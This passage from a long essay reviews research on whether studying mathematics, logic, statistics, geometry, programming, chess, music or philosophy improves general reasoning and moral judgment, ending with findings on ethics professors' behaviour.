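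Hauspie, Duyck and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is studying latin associated with (Non–)linguistic cognitive transfer?* that the case for Latin's cognitive benefits rests mainly on dated research whose methods cannot support strong claims.

### Two years of graduate school

Lehman and colleagues thought psychologists had given up on formal discipline too quickly. They tested students of law, medicine, psychology and chemistry at the University of Michigan at the start of graduate school, and many of them again two years later. Some questions concerned statistics and research methods, often in everyday settings. One asked why baseball players who lead the league after two weeks never keep up such a high average all season. The answer is that part of their early success was luck. Other questions required conditional reasoning, or drawing conclusions from statements of the form "if p, then q".

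The psychology students improved greatly on the questions about statistics and methods, the medical students improved moderately, and the law and chemistry students did not improve significantly. Among the students followed over time, the gain was about 1.1 standard deviations of individual change for the 24 in psychology and about 0.3 for the 87 in medicine. These are rough effect sizes, calculated by dividing the test statistics Lehman and colleagues reported by the square root of the sample size. Practice at the test is unlikely to explain the gains, because another group of medical students took it twice, six weeks apart, and did no better the second time.

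A smaller comparison at the University of California, Los Angeles suggests that the content of the training mattered. In the social branches of psychology, first-year students averaged 40.5% on the questions about statistics and methods, and third-year students averaged 64.2%. In branches closer to natural science, such as physiological psychology, the averages were 47.4% and 36.1%, but these groups had only eight and nine students, so the difference could easily be chance. Chemistry students averaged 29.0% in the first year and 33.8% in the third. Lehman and colleagues suggest that social psychologists constantly apply rules about evidence to everyday events, whereas chemists deal with little uncertainty in their first years.

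The Michigan results are less clear for conditional reasoning. Students of law, medicine and psychology improved over the two years by roughly 0.3 to 0.5 standard deviations on the same rough measure, while the chemists did not improve. But only 18 chemists remained to take the second test, and the differences in improvement between the four fields were not statistically significant. *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, a later essay by Nisbett, reports that two years of graduate philosophy did not improve conditional reasoning but did help students solve some kinds of syllogism and think of damaging objections to a claim.

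Lehman and colleagues concluded that a version of formal discipline is correct, though it is much narrower than the one that kept Latin in schools. On their account, people can learn an abstract rule in one setting and apply it in many others, provided the rule improves on something they already half understand, such as that a small sample can mislead. They doubted that the rules of mathematics and formal logic play much part in everyday reasoning, even when students learn them well. Training in chemistry, though demanding and highly technical, had no measurable effect on the kinds of reasoning they studied.

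Psychologists learn to watch for selection effects. Nisbett gives the example of a slimming club whose members lost an average of 9.7 pounds in three months. Only 81 of the 138 people who joined stayed that long, and those who were not losing weight may have left. The Michigan test included a question about the supposed benefit of Latin for SAT scores. Selection effects are also a concern in the Michigan study, because nobody randomly assigned students to psychology or chemistry. Still, it is hard to believe that future psychologists would have learned so much about control groups without the training.

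### A year of A-level mathematics

Mathematics has better evidence in its favour than Latin. Lehman and Nisbett followed American undergraduates over four years and found that natural-science students who took more mathematics courses tended to improve more in conditional reasoning. This fits the theory that studying mathematics improves reasoning, but keener or abler students may also have chosen more mathematics. A 2009 study by Inglis and Simpson found that English mathematics undergraduates arrived at university better at conditional reasoning than other students of similar intelligence, but their conditional reasoning did not change during their first year. Either their earlier mathematics had improved their reasoning, or people who already reasoned well were more likely to choose mathematics.

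Attridge and Inglis tried to settle the matter by starting earlier. In England, pupils can give up mathematics at 16 or take it for two more years, at A-level. They tested 44 pupils taking A-level mathematics and 38 taking English literature without mathematics, at the beginning and end of the first year. The test has 32 questions about imaginary pairs of letters and numbers. Each gives a rule, such as "if the letter is T, then the number is 7", and one further fact, and asks whether a conclusion must follow. There are four types of question:

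| Inference | Further fact | Proposed conclusion | Valid? | Change in acceptance by mathematics pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | The letter is T | The number is 7 | Yes | Up 0.41 |
| Denying the antecedent | The letter is not T | The number is not 7 | No | Down 0.61 |
| Affirming the consequent | The number is 7 | The letter is T | No | Down 0.47 |
| Modus tollens | The number is not 7 | The letter is not T | Yes | Down 0.45 |

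The changes are in standard deviations. The mathematics pupils moved towards the right answer on the first three types and away from it on modus tollens. The literature pupils did not change significantly on any of the four. Across all the questions, the mathematics pupils' number of correct answers rose by 0.49 standard deviations over the year.

Their mistakes make sense if they had come to think that a rule is relevant only when its first part is true. Psychologists call this the "defective" reading of a conditional, though many regard it as fairly sophisticated. A pupil who reads the rule this way sees that it applies when the letter is T. When he learns only that the number is not 7, the rule seems irrelevant, so he rejects the conclusion that the letter is not T. He can still reach the right answer by reasoning that if the letter were T, the number would be 7, and since it isn't, the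 letter is not T. Fewer pupils reasoned this way after a year of mathematics than before it. Their answers moved 0.88 standard deviations closer to the defective reading, a larger shift than the one towards correct logic.

Attridge and Inglis suggest that ordinary school mathematics trains people to work forwards. A pupil solving an equation assumes it is true and works out what follows. He gets little practice in reasoning back from a false result to a false assumption, as a proof by contradiction requires. The course included no work on proof, and only one of the 929 examination questions they checked contained an explicit "if … then" sentence.

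Modus tollens matters outside mathematics. Suppose a letting agent tells a tenant that if he had registered her deposit, she would have received a certificate. She hasn't received one, so she can conclude that he did not register it, and she may be about to catch him in a lie. Attridge and Inglis tested only arguments about letters and numbers, so their results don't show that A-level mathematics makes people worse at catching dishonest agents, or that pupils who reject more bad arguments about letters and numbers will reject more bad arguments about people.

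The study also gives real examples of the selection effect shown in the table of Latin pupils. On a pattern-puzzle test of general intelligence, the mathematics pupils' average rose from 9.6 to 10.6 out of 18, and the literature pupils' average rose from 6.9 to 7.3. The gains did not differ significantly, and most of the gap was there at the start. The two groups started with about the same scores on conditional reasoning, but then their scores diverged. Changes in intelligence scores or in the habit of checking intuitive answers did not explain the divergence. The pupils seem to have learned something fairly specific from mathematics, which is not what one would expect if mathematics had strengthened a general ability to reason.

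Comparing people at different levels of mathematics does not, on its own, show whether studying mathematics improves reasoning or whether better reasoners choose to study more of it. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* compares groups ranging from introductory students to academics, but the advanced students had already chosen to take more mathematics at high school.

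### Compulsory mathematics in Cyprus

Pupils who choose A-level mathematics probably like it, and reluctant pupils might not benefit as much. Cyprus requires everyone to study mathematics until 18 but offers a demanding course and a light one. *The development of reasoning skills during compulsory 16 to 18 mathematics education* (Attridge, Doritou and Inglis) followed 188 pupils at one Cypriot school for two years. Those on the demanding course had seven lessons a week in the first year and six in the second, including a good deal of formal geometry with proofs. Those on the light course had three in the first year and two in the second.

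The two groups began with similar scores on the letters and numbers. Over the two years, the pupils on the demanding course moved 0.69 standard deviations towards logically correct answers, and those on the light course did not change. The defective reading did not become significantly more common in either group. Attridge and colleagues suspect that learning proofs caused the difference between Cyprus and England. That is plausible, but when they compared the patterns of change in the two countries directly, they found no significant difference.

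Attridge and colleagues also tested belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows from the premises. For example, "All mammals can walk; whales are mammals; therefore whales can walk" is valid, although its conclusion is false. On a scale from −4 to 4, where 0 means no bias, the average for pupils on the demanding course fell from 1.84 to 0.98, while the average for those on the light course did not change significantly. However, neither group answered more of these questions correctly overall. Pupils on the demanding course relied less on their beliefs, but apparently lost as much accuracy on some questions as they gained on others.

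This is limited evidence about moral judgment. The instructions told pupils to ignore their beliefs, and pupils who can do so are better at recognising valid arguments. But most people reject a premise of the valid argument about the patient with dementia because of their beliefs, and the test did not measure whether pupils knew when to consult theirs.

The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. The pupils on the demanding course studied harder mathematics, spent more hours on it and had probably chosen it because they were interested in the subject or good at it. Attridge and colleagues point out that separating these explanations would require randomly assigning pupils to different levels and hours of mathematics. Many pupils also did not complete every test, and the results on conditional reasoning include only 107 of the 188. The comparison does not support the idea that a small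 amount of compulsory mathematics improves everyone's reasoning, though it cannot rule out that reluctant pupils would benefit from the full course.

### From the tests to moral judgment

None of these researchers tested students' moral judgment or observed how they treated other people. Any link to moral judgment would have to come through the kinds of reasoning they did measure. Attridge and colleagues cite the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who argued that modern life increasingly resembles such reasoning tests, for example when people work out whether they qualify for benefits or whether a company has broken a contract. A tenant who reasons well about such things can better defend herself, and a decent agent who reasons well about them will make fewer honest mistakes about what he owes her.

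Some questions in the Michigan study come closer to moral matters. In one, a mayor defends an unpopular police chief by pointing out that crime has fallen by 12% since the chief took office. The best reply is that crime fell by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby. Someone who has learned to look for that comparison will be slower to credit or blame people for things they did not cause. That helps moral judgment, but it comes from training in research methods, not from geometry or Latin.

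In another question with the same form as the drinking-age puzzle, a health official at Manila airport must make sure that everyone entering the country has been inoculated against cholera, and the student has to choose which passengers' forms to turn over. A student who gets this right knows how to find passengers who may have broken the rule, but has not had to decide what the official should do with a frightened family whose papers are not in order.

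## Experiments in teaching logic, proof and programming

Students who choose mathematics or psychology differ from those who don't, so even careful records of their progress leave some doubt about whether the course caused the result. Researchers can reduce that doubt by giving similar groups different lessons and then the same test.

### A semester of logic

Wason's card puzzle, known as the selection task, is a common test of conditional reasoning. To test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other, people must make a decision about each of the four cards:

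- A: turn it over, because any number except 4 on the back would break the rule.
- K: leave it, because the rule says nothing about cards without an A.
- 4: leave it, because no letter on the back could break the rule. An A would fit, and so would a K.
- 7: turn it over, because an A on the back would break the rule.

The puzzle requires only modus ponens (for the A) and modus tollens (for the 7), which every introductory logic course covers. Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver (1986), in *Pragmatic versus Syntactic Approaches to Training Deductive Reasoning*, gave puzzles of this type to students in introductory logic classes at the beginning and end of a semester. After about 40 hours of teaching, their scores had risen by only about 3 percentage points, a gain that could easily have been due to chance.

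A much shorter lesson worked better. Cheng and colleagues improved other students' choices on the selection task by briefly teaching them how to check whether people have met an obligation. The lesson used one of the pragmatic reasoning schemas that Cheng and Holyoak had proposed. Suppose the rule is that if a tenant pays a deposit, the agent must register it. An inspector should check the tenants who paid and the tenants whose deposits the agent never registered. She can ignore tenants who paid nothing and deposits that are registered. Her two checks correspond to the A and 7 cards. In another of their experiments, students improved when they both learned the logical rule and worked through example selection problems, but neither helped much alone.

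These results show that people can learn a rule of logic and still fail to use it on an unfamiliar puzzle. But the selection task is unusually hard, so logic courses could still improve easier kinds of reasoning outside logic. *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching* (Stenning, 1995) compared an undergraduate course that used a graphical computer program with one that taught logic traditionally, by manipulating symbols. It found significant transfer from the courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems.

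### Twenty-five minutes on sample size

Training in statistics carried over much better. Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, taught people the law of large numbers, which implies that a large random sample is usually a better guide than a small one. They randomly assigned 347 adults and high-school students, in small groups, to one of five conditions. In the first, people read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn of red and blue ones. In the second, they read three worked problems, and in the third they did both. In the fourth, they read only a one-sentence statement of the law with a brief example, and in the fifth they had no lesson.

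Everyone then wrote answers to problems about everyday life. In one, Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one is fixed. A good answer is that Keith has seen far fewer plays than the old man. Other problems were more personal, such as choosing between two colleges based on one's own impressions and those of friends.

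| Lesson | Answers that used a statistical idea | Share of those that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence statement | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and gumballs | 56% | 67% |
| Worked problems | 54% | 66% |
| Explanation, gumballs and worked problems | 64% | 71% |

The worked problems all concerned measurable things, such as car repairs and sports results, yet they helped just as much on problems about slot machines and personal impressions. In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, Fong and colleagues varied the subject of the worked problems, and students did not improve more on the kind of problem they had studied than on the others. This is hard to explain if people learn only habits tied to particular subjects.

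These results call for caution because people took the test immediately after the lesson, and their booklets told them that the law might help with many of the problems. That hint may have helped people use what they had just learned, though it was not enough by itself, since those who had read only the one-sentence statement did no better than those with no lesson.

Fong and colleagues therefore ran another experiment without the hint. They telephoned 193 men taking an introductory statistics course, a random half in the first week of the semester and the other half in the last week. They described the call as a survey of students' opinions on sport, so the students had no reason to connect it with their statistics lessons. They asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The statistical answer is that an exceptional season is partly luck, and 16% of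 the students gave an answer of this kind at the start of the semester, compared with 37% at the end. On the question about early batting averages, which Lehman and colleagues also used, the share rose from 50% to 70%. Answers to two other questions did not improve. The experiment had no comparison group outside the course, so some of the gain may have come from other classes that semester.

This evidence bears directly on one part of social judgment, forming impressions of people from brief encounters. A letting agent who meets a tenant on a bad day may decide that she is difficult, and an agent who understands sample size should be slower to do so. But people are least likely to think of chance when they are judging something personal. In the first experiment, they used statistical ideas in 75% of their answers to problems with obvious randomness, but in only 33% of their answers about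 subjective impressions. When they did use these ideas, they used them about equally well on both kinds of problem, so their main difficulty was noticing that the ideas applied. The lesson raised both percentages by similar amounts, which left a large gap.

The training also made people slightly more likely to object that a sample was too small when it was large enough. On three of the seven problems that could reveal this mistake, Fong and colleagues found that about 16% of the trained people made it, compared with about 10% of the others.

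Fong and colleagues argue that people already half understand the law of large numbers because they meet it everywhere, which may explain why a short lesson on statistics did more than a semester of logic. They avoided problems that almost nobody solves without training, and they warn that brief lessons may not help with those. The two studies also used very different tests, so their results don't show that logic is harder to transfer in general.

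### Geometry lessons about advertisements and awards

The best-known attempt to improve everyday thinking by teaching geometry was a course called The Nature of Proof. Harold Fawcett taught it in the 1930s at Ohio State University's experimental school and published an account of it in 1938. *A Geometry Course That Changed Their Lives* (Flener, 2001) describes the first lesson, which contained no geometry. Fawcett asked his pupils whether the school should give awards for "outstanding achievement in the school". They soon found they disagreed about what a school was. Twelve thought it was a building, ten thought it was a place for learning things, and three thought it was any experience from which one learns. They went on to discuss whether a librarian is a teacher and what makes a book obscene.

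Massimiano (1955), in *The Influence of the Study of Plane Geometry on Critical Thinking*, reports that 25 pupils met four times a week for two school years. Without a textbook, they wrote their own definitions, chose their own assumptions and worked out what followed. They also applied the method of proof to editorials, advertisements, political speeches and court evidence, looking for the assumptions behind each conclusion.

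Fawcett wanted the course to change how pupils behaved. He thought a pupil who understood proof would ask for definitions and evidence, and keep re-examining the assumptions that guided his own actions. He gave pupils written tests before and after the course. One question described a cigarette advertisement in which the singer Bing Crosby says he smokes a certain brand because his throat is his fortune. Pupils had to list the facts that someone would need to prove before the advertisement should influence them.

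He compared four classes: his own, a conventional geometry class at the same school, and two geometry classes at another school. His class improved, while both classes at the other school got slightly worse. His pupils did not fall behind in geometry. Their median score on a state test was 52, compared with 36.5 for pupils across Ohio.

But the conventional class at Fawcett's school improved too, which counts against one of his conclusions, that the usual geometry course does not improve reflective thinking. The school itself may have caused some of the improvement in both classes. It was a progressive school that encouraged open-ended inquiry in every subject, and its pupils were not typical. In one class from those years, 88% of the fathers had attended college. The fairest measure of his course's effect is therefore how much more his pupils improved than those in the conventional class.

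Gilbert Ulmer's *Teaching Geometry to Cultivate Reflective Thinking* (1939) makes it less likely that the results depended entirely on one gifted teacher. Ulmer studied 1,239 high-school pupils. Some had teachers who used geometry to teach methods of thinking and applied those methods outside mathematics. These pupils gained more in reflective thinking than pupils in conventional geometry classes, at all levels of measured intelligence, and learned no less geometry. Ulmer concluded that even good geometry teaching does little for reflective thinking unless teachers treat such thinking as a goal in its own right.

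Fawcett's and Ulmer's results are the most favourable to formal discipline, and the closest to social judgment, since pupils practised on arguments that people use to persuade each other. The results don't show whether the geometry was necessary, because neither Fawcett nor Ulmer compared pupils who studied only proofs, only public arguments, both or neither.

*An Experimental Study to Determine the Effectiveness of Two Types of Geometric Exercises* (Sankey, 1959) compared two groups of 30 tenth-graders matched for intelligence and critical thinking. Sankey varied only the geometry exercises. One group did ordinary exercises, which tell pupils what to prove. The other had to work out which of several possible conclusions followed, if any. After two months, the second group had not gained more in critical thinking than the first. Sankey measured this with the Watson-Glaser test, which asks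 people to judge inferences, spot assumptions and evaluate arguments. According to Massimiano, some of its questions concern neutral subjects and others concern emotive ones, such as race and political parties.

In a study published in 1941, Edward Glaser, one of the test's designers, had teachers give lessons on evidence and argument in high-school English classes. Their pupils gained more in critical thinking than pupils in ordinary English classes, so practice on arguments can help without any geometry.

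Massimiano also describes an earlier experiment with results slightly more favourable to geometry. In 1925, Winona Perry taught one group of pupils general reasoning techniques, such as "if … then" thinking, and had them apply these only to geometry. The group improved markedly on problems outside mathematics, especially those that resembled geometric proofs. The average pupils benefited most, while the method seemed to harm the very strongest. So geometry can be useful for practising a method that the teacher has made explicit, but on balance, deliberately teaching methods of argument seems to have mattered more than the geometry.

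None of these tests measured moral judgment. A pupil who asks what an advertisement assumes is harder to deceive, but not necessarily fairer to others. The only evidence about conduct is anecdotal. Flener interviewed 21 members of a class of 57 that had graduated from Fawcett's school about sixty years earlier. One said the course had helped her calm an angry church meeting and bring it to a reasoned conclusion. But Flener admired the course, had no comparison group, and thought these were probably not the pupils Fawcett had tested. Another former pupil warned that nobody could separate Fawcett's message from his character. By all accounts Fawcett was unusually kind, and his pupils may have learned from that too.

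### Programming

In the 1980s, people had hopes for programming similar to those they had once had for geometry. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who helped create the programming language Logo, argued in *Mindstorms* (1980) that children who program a computer learn to think about their own thinking. In Logo, a child writes instructions that move a "turtle" to draw shapes. When the drawing comes out wrong, she has to work out which instruction was wrong.

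Roy Pea and Midian Kurland tested whether learning to program in Logo made children better planners by asking them to plan an efficient order for a set of classroom chores. In results published in 1984, children who had spent a school year with Logo planned no better than children who had not. David Klahr and Sharon Carver had more success in 1988 by teaching children a method for finding errors in programs. Children learned to compare the result with what they wanted, describe the difference, guess what kind of mistake could have caused it and look for the part of the program likely to contain that mistake. Afterwards, they were better at correcting written directions that had nothing to do with computers.

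Many more studies followed. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2019) combined 105 of them in a meta-analysis. Pupils who learned programming did better on other tests by an average of 0.49 standard deviations. The average was 0.75 for skills close to programming (near transfer) and 0.47 for less similar skills (far transfer). The benefits were largest for creative thinking, mathematics and the ability to monitor one's own thinking, and smaller for general reasoning. Reading and writing improved little, if at all.

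The average far-transfer effect was large, at nearly half a standard deviation, but programming alone may not have caused it. The studies varied in what the comparison pupils did, and many of those pupils continued with their normal lessons. Scherer and colleagues did not analyse moral judgment.

### Chess, music and the comparison group

The choice of comparison group can change a study's result a great deal. Suppose a school starts a chess club, and the members' mathematics scores rise by 6 points over a term, while the scores of pupils in ordinary lessons rise by 2. Chess seems to have added 4 points. But if pupils in a new draughts club gain 5 points, the chess players gained only 1 point more than them. The other 3 points may have come from extra attention, the excitement of something new or the expectation of doing better. Researchers call the draughts players an active control group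 because they also get an engaging new activity.

Research on chess shows the same problem. In 2016, the psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies of chess lessons and found an average benefit of about 0.34 standard deviations for school and cognitive skills. Hardly any of the studies compared chess with another activity. Sala, Gobet and two colleagues then ran their own experiments. In the larger one, with 233 children, some had 25 hours of chess, some played draughts and the rest continued as normal. Afterwards, the three groups did not differ significantly in solving mathematical problems. An English trial in 100 primary schools, also published in 2016, found that a year after the lessons ended, pupils in the schools that taught chess were no better at mathematics than those in the other schools.

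In a 2020 meta-analysis, Sala and Gobet combined 54 studies of music training, covering almost 7,000 children, and found an average benefit of about 0.18 standard deviations for cognitive and academic skills. The benefit was about zero in studies that assigned children randomly and gave the comparison group another activity.

Sala, Gobet and colleagues had already published a meta-analysis of meta-analyses, *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019). It covered chess, music, video games and exercises for working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Memory exercises improved performance on similar memory tasks, but average far transfer was zero once the team accounted for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. The remaining differences between programmes were no larger than expected by chance. The researchers concluded that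 the failure of trained skills to generalise is a constant feature of human thinking.

That conclusion goes too far. Their analysis is strong evidence against the idea that demanding mental exercise makes people better at everything. But most of the programmes had people practise an activity, rather than teaching them a principle and showing where else it applied, as Fong and colleagues did. The analysis did not include lessons in statistics, argument or programming, and it covered cognitive and academic outcomes, so it provides no direct evidence about how people treat one another.

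### Teaching the principle the problem needs

*Easier Said Than Taught* (2026), a review of research in higher education, also concludes that teaching critical thinking within a subject helps students with similar problems, but that transfer to unfamiliar ones is still hard to achieve. American Educator's *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (2020) gives a reason to expect the improvement on similar problems. If teachers tell students that a strategy suits a certain type of problem and have them practise it, students will use it when they meet that type again.

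*Identifying obstacles to transfer of critical thinking skills*, by van Peppen and van Gog, reports experiments in which students had lessons and practice in avoiding biased reasoning. The students improved on the kinds of problem they had practised and on similar ones, and slightly on very different ones. Prompting them to recall what they had learned, or helping them to recognise where it applied, made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that the students had trouble working out how a familiar principle fitted a new problem, rather than remembering the principle or seeing that they needed it.

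In the successful experiments, students learned an explicit principle or method that they needed for the test problems, and in most of these experiments they also practised using it on realistic cases. Klahr and Carver's pupils learned a method for finding mistakes and were then tested on finding them. Fawcett's pupils learned to look for assumptions in advertisements and were tested on the same task. By contrast, the children who played chess practised hard but learned no principle that would help them with a mathematics problem. The logic students learned the right principle, but they had little practice in their course at recognising it outside logic.

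The people who learned about sample size only from gumballs are a partial exception, because they saw no everyday examples before the test. But they had learned exactly the principle the problems required, and had read in their booklets that it might be useful.

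## Formal ability and moral judgment in people

Psychologists who tested moral judgment itself mostly used Kohlberg's stages, and several asked whether people must be able to reason logically before they can reason from moral principles.

### Logic as a precondition for moral principles

Kohlberg's theory grew out of the work of Jean Piaget, a Swiss psychologist who thought that children's reasoning develops through a fixed sequence of periods. In the last period, formal operations, which starts at about age eleven, children can reason about possibilities as well as things in front of them. In one of Piaget's tests, a child has four colourless liquids and a bottle of drops, and must find out which liquids turn yellow when mixed with the drops. Younger children try a few combinations and lose track, while a child who has reached formal operations works through the 15 possible combinations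 in order. Crain (1985), in *Theories of Development*, notes that Piaget also found changes in moral judgment between the ages of 10 and 12, just as formal operations begin. Younger children judge an act mainly by how much damage it does, while older ones are more likely to consider the motive.

Kohlberg thought mathematical and logical operations underlie moral ones, according to *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development*. He and his colleagues proposed that formal operations are necessary but not sufficient for principled moral reasoning (stages 5 and 6). This is plausible, because someone who criticises a law by asking what everyone could agree to has to imagine laws that don't exist. Kohlberg thought moral development also depends on understanding other people's perspectives. He held that nobody can leave the self-interested first two stages without being able to keep several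 people's points of view in mind at once (Snarey and Samuelson, 2014, *Lawrence Kohlberg's Revolutionary Ideas*).

Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports formal training less than it seems to. Pupils who lack the logical ability would remove one obstacle to better moral judgment by acquiring it, but others might remain. The hypothesis predicts no benefit from further logical ability for pupils who already have enough to pass Piaget's tests, and most people who take advanced mathematics could presumably pass them before they started.

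Researchers usually tested the hypothesis by giving the same people both kinds of problem. They expected to find people with formal operations at every moral stage, but nobody who reasoned from principles without formal operations. Rowe's *Ego Identity Status, Formal Operations, and Moral Development*, a master's thesis whose results appeared in a journal in 1980, reports a study of 26 students and university staff aged 18 to 26. The participants worked on the problem with the liquids and another with a beam balance, and answered Kohlberg's dilemmas. Nobody reasoned at stage 5 or 6 without formal operations. The two most common patterns, which covered 38% of the participants, combined formal operations with the conventional morality of stages 3 and 4, so formal operations were clearly not enough for principled reasoning.

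The absence of exceptions is weak evidence, as Rowe recognised, because a small study could easily find none even if the hypothesis were false. Suppose that 20 of 26 people have reached formal operations and that five of them reason at stage 5 or 6. If the two abilities were unrelated, the chance that all five would be among the 20 is (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) / (26 × 25 × 24 × 23 × 22), or about 24%.

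Studies of children have a different problem, which is that age can explain the correlations they find. Smith (1978), in *Moral Reasoning*, found positive correlations between logical thinking, moral reasoning and the ability to take another person's role in 100 children aged eight to 14. But any two abilities that grow with age will correlate in such a group, even if neither affects the other.

The Canadian psychologist Lawrence Walker used a better method. He tried to move people up a stage and looked at who moved. In an experiment published in 1980, he presented stage 3 arguments to children who reasoned at stage 2. The children advanced to stage 3 only if they already had both the logical and the perspective-taking ability that the theory requires. In an earlier experiment with adolescent girls, he found a similar logical requirement for moving from stage 3 to stage 4.

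These experiments support the idea that some logical ability comes first. However, Walker did not teach anyone logic, so they don't show that teaching it would raise anyone's moral stage. They also concern steps well below the principled stages. Brief moral training has a mixed record, which Berkowitz reviews in *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion*. In Elliot Turiel's 1966 experiment, people who heard arguments from one stage above their own hardly developed, and did better than the comparison group mainly because that group had slipped back. In a 1973 experiment by Charles Keasey, people who heard such arguments had gained more than others the next day, but not two weeks later.

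### What the stage tests reward

Much of the link between logic and moral stage may arise because the scale gives higher scores to reasoning from abstract principles. Snarey and Samuelson describe a person at stage 5 as logically organising rights and values into a hierarchy, from most to least fundamental. Two letting agents might both give a tenant more time to dispute a deduction. One explains that the tenant was frightened and that he would have wanted the same in her place. The other says that fair procedures are a precondition of any contract that free people could accept. The first agent sounds like stage 3 and the second like stage 5, although they did the same thing and the first may have understood the tenant better.

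Wording also affects which moral arguments people prefer. In a 1973 study, James Rest, who later led the design of the DIT, found that people tended to prefer the highest-stage argument he showed them. He and others took this as a sign that people recognise better moral reasoning. But Berkowitz describes a 1979 study by Moran and Joniak in which people preferred lower-stage statements when these were worded more elaborately. The crude bargain "I'll help him because he'll owe me" could be reworded as "a reciprocal arrangement from which both parties may reasonably expect to benefit" without changing the reasoning. Years of education teach people to write and admire the more elaborate wording.

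Kohlberg himself was unsure about the top of his scale. By 1976, the boys he had followed since the 1950s were adults, and none had reached stage 6. He joked that perhaps all the stage 6 people of the 1960s had been wiped out, or "maybe it was all my imagination in the first place". In one of Berkowitz's studies, only one of 82 undergraduates scored above stage 4, and that student scored lower on a later test. Yet Rowe placed two of his 26 participants at stage 6. Comparisons between studies that differ this much are weak evidence.

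*Postformal and Postconventional Reasoning in Educationally Advanced Adults* (Markoulis, 1989) provides the most direct comparison between scientific and other training. Markoulis gave 100 secondary-school teachers a test of moral reasoning and a set of cognitive tasks harder than Piaget's. Teachers who did better on some of the cognitive tasks also tended to reason at higher moral stages. More teachers with a science background than with a humanities background reached the top moral group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study could have missed a modest effect with only 100 teachers, and it did not assign them to science or the humanities. Still, if scientific training greatly improved moral reasoning, the teachers with a science background would probably have done clearly better.

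### Teaching moral reasoning directly

Lessons in moral reasoning itself improve moral judgment more. In *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (1985), Andre Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma combined 55 studies of programmes meant to improve moral judgment, all of which used the DIT. Participants ranged from junior-high-school pupils to adults, and programmes lasted from a few hours to a year. Discussing moral dilemmas raised scores by about 0.4 standard deviations. Psychological development programmes, which encourage people to reflect on themselves and their relations with others, raised scores nearly as much. Ordinary courses in the humanities and social studies raised them by only about 0.1 standard deviations.

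The advantage of discussing dilemmas may come partly from the test, which also consists of dilemmas. Thorndike would have expected people who spend weeks discussing what someone should do in a hard case to get better at a test on hard cases. Some of the advantage may also come from selection, if such programmes attract keen teachers and willing students.

The review did not cover mathematics courses. But if a social studies course, which deals with how people live together, hardly changes DIT scores, a geometry course would probably not change them more.

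Berkowitz's review suggests why discussion might work. In an experiment with John Gibbs and John Broughton, he had pairs of undergraduates discuss moral dilemmas five times over about two months, with no teacher present. The students who developed most had a partner who reasoned about a third of a stage above them. Those whose partner was at the same stage or much further ahead developed less. In transcripts of classroom discussions, Berkowitz also found that successful teachers mostly asked questions and pointed out contradictions, and left the arguing to the students. This fits Singer's view that people revise their principles when they have to defend them to others. It gives less support to the idea that practising deduction alone would lead people to revise them.

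### Philosophers as thinkers and as judges

Philosophers practice argument more than almost anyone, and many of them study formal logic, so philosophy students offer a test of what such practice does. In 2024, the philosophers Prinzing and Vazquez reviewed the evidence in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* They found that philosophers were on average better at logical reasoning, more reflective and more open-minded than other people, but found no good evidence that studying philosophy was the cause.

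A year later they had much better data, on more than half a million undergraduates at hundreds of American institutions. According to Dartmouth's *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers* (2025), they compared students' scores on the GRE, a test for graduate-school applicants, after adjusting for their SAT scores from before college. They also compared students' survey answers at the end of college, adjusting for their answers at the beginning. The resulting paper, *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, reports a clear selection effect in which students with stronger verbal abilities and more curiosity were more likely to choose philosophy. After the adjustment, philosophy majors still did better than all other majors on tests of verbal and logical reasoning and on a measure of intellectual habits.

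This is among the best evidence that training in argument improves thinking beyond the arguments studied. The adjustment can't remove every difference between the students, because two people with the same SAT score may differ in how much they enjoy a hard argument. The outcomes also don't include moral judgment.

Professional philosophers' judgments of hard moral cases can depend on the order in which the cases are presented. In research published in 2012, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman showed people pairs of moral cases in different orders. In one case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a man in front of the trolley. People who read about the pushing first were more likely to judge the two acts alike. The order has no moral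 importance, but it affected philosophers' judgments about as much as those of academics in other fields and people outside universities. It also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

In a follow-up published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether more careful thought would remove the effect of order. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The order still mattered, and it mattered just as much to philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or already had a stable opinion about it.

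A philosopher who is unsure about the trolley problem may still judge well in ordinary life, where cases don't come in balanced pairs. But if training in argument made moral judgments more reliable, we would expect the benefit to appear first on problems philosophers have discussed for decades.

### How ethics professors behave

Moral judgment could also improve without changing conduct. In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) examined whether people who think about ethics professionally behave better than others. They surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. Schwitzgebel and Rust also checked actual behaviour on some issues, because people may lie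 about such things.

The ethicists had stricter standards on some issues, but did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any issue. According to Schwitzgebel's blog post *The moral behavior of ethics professors* (2013), 60% of ethicists said it was bad to regularly eat the meat of mammals, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields. Yet the ethicists were no less likely to say they had eaten such meat at their last dinner. The post also quotes Randy Cohen, who wrote a newspaper column on ethics for years and said the work had made him acutely aware of his own transgressions, which he found demoralising.

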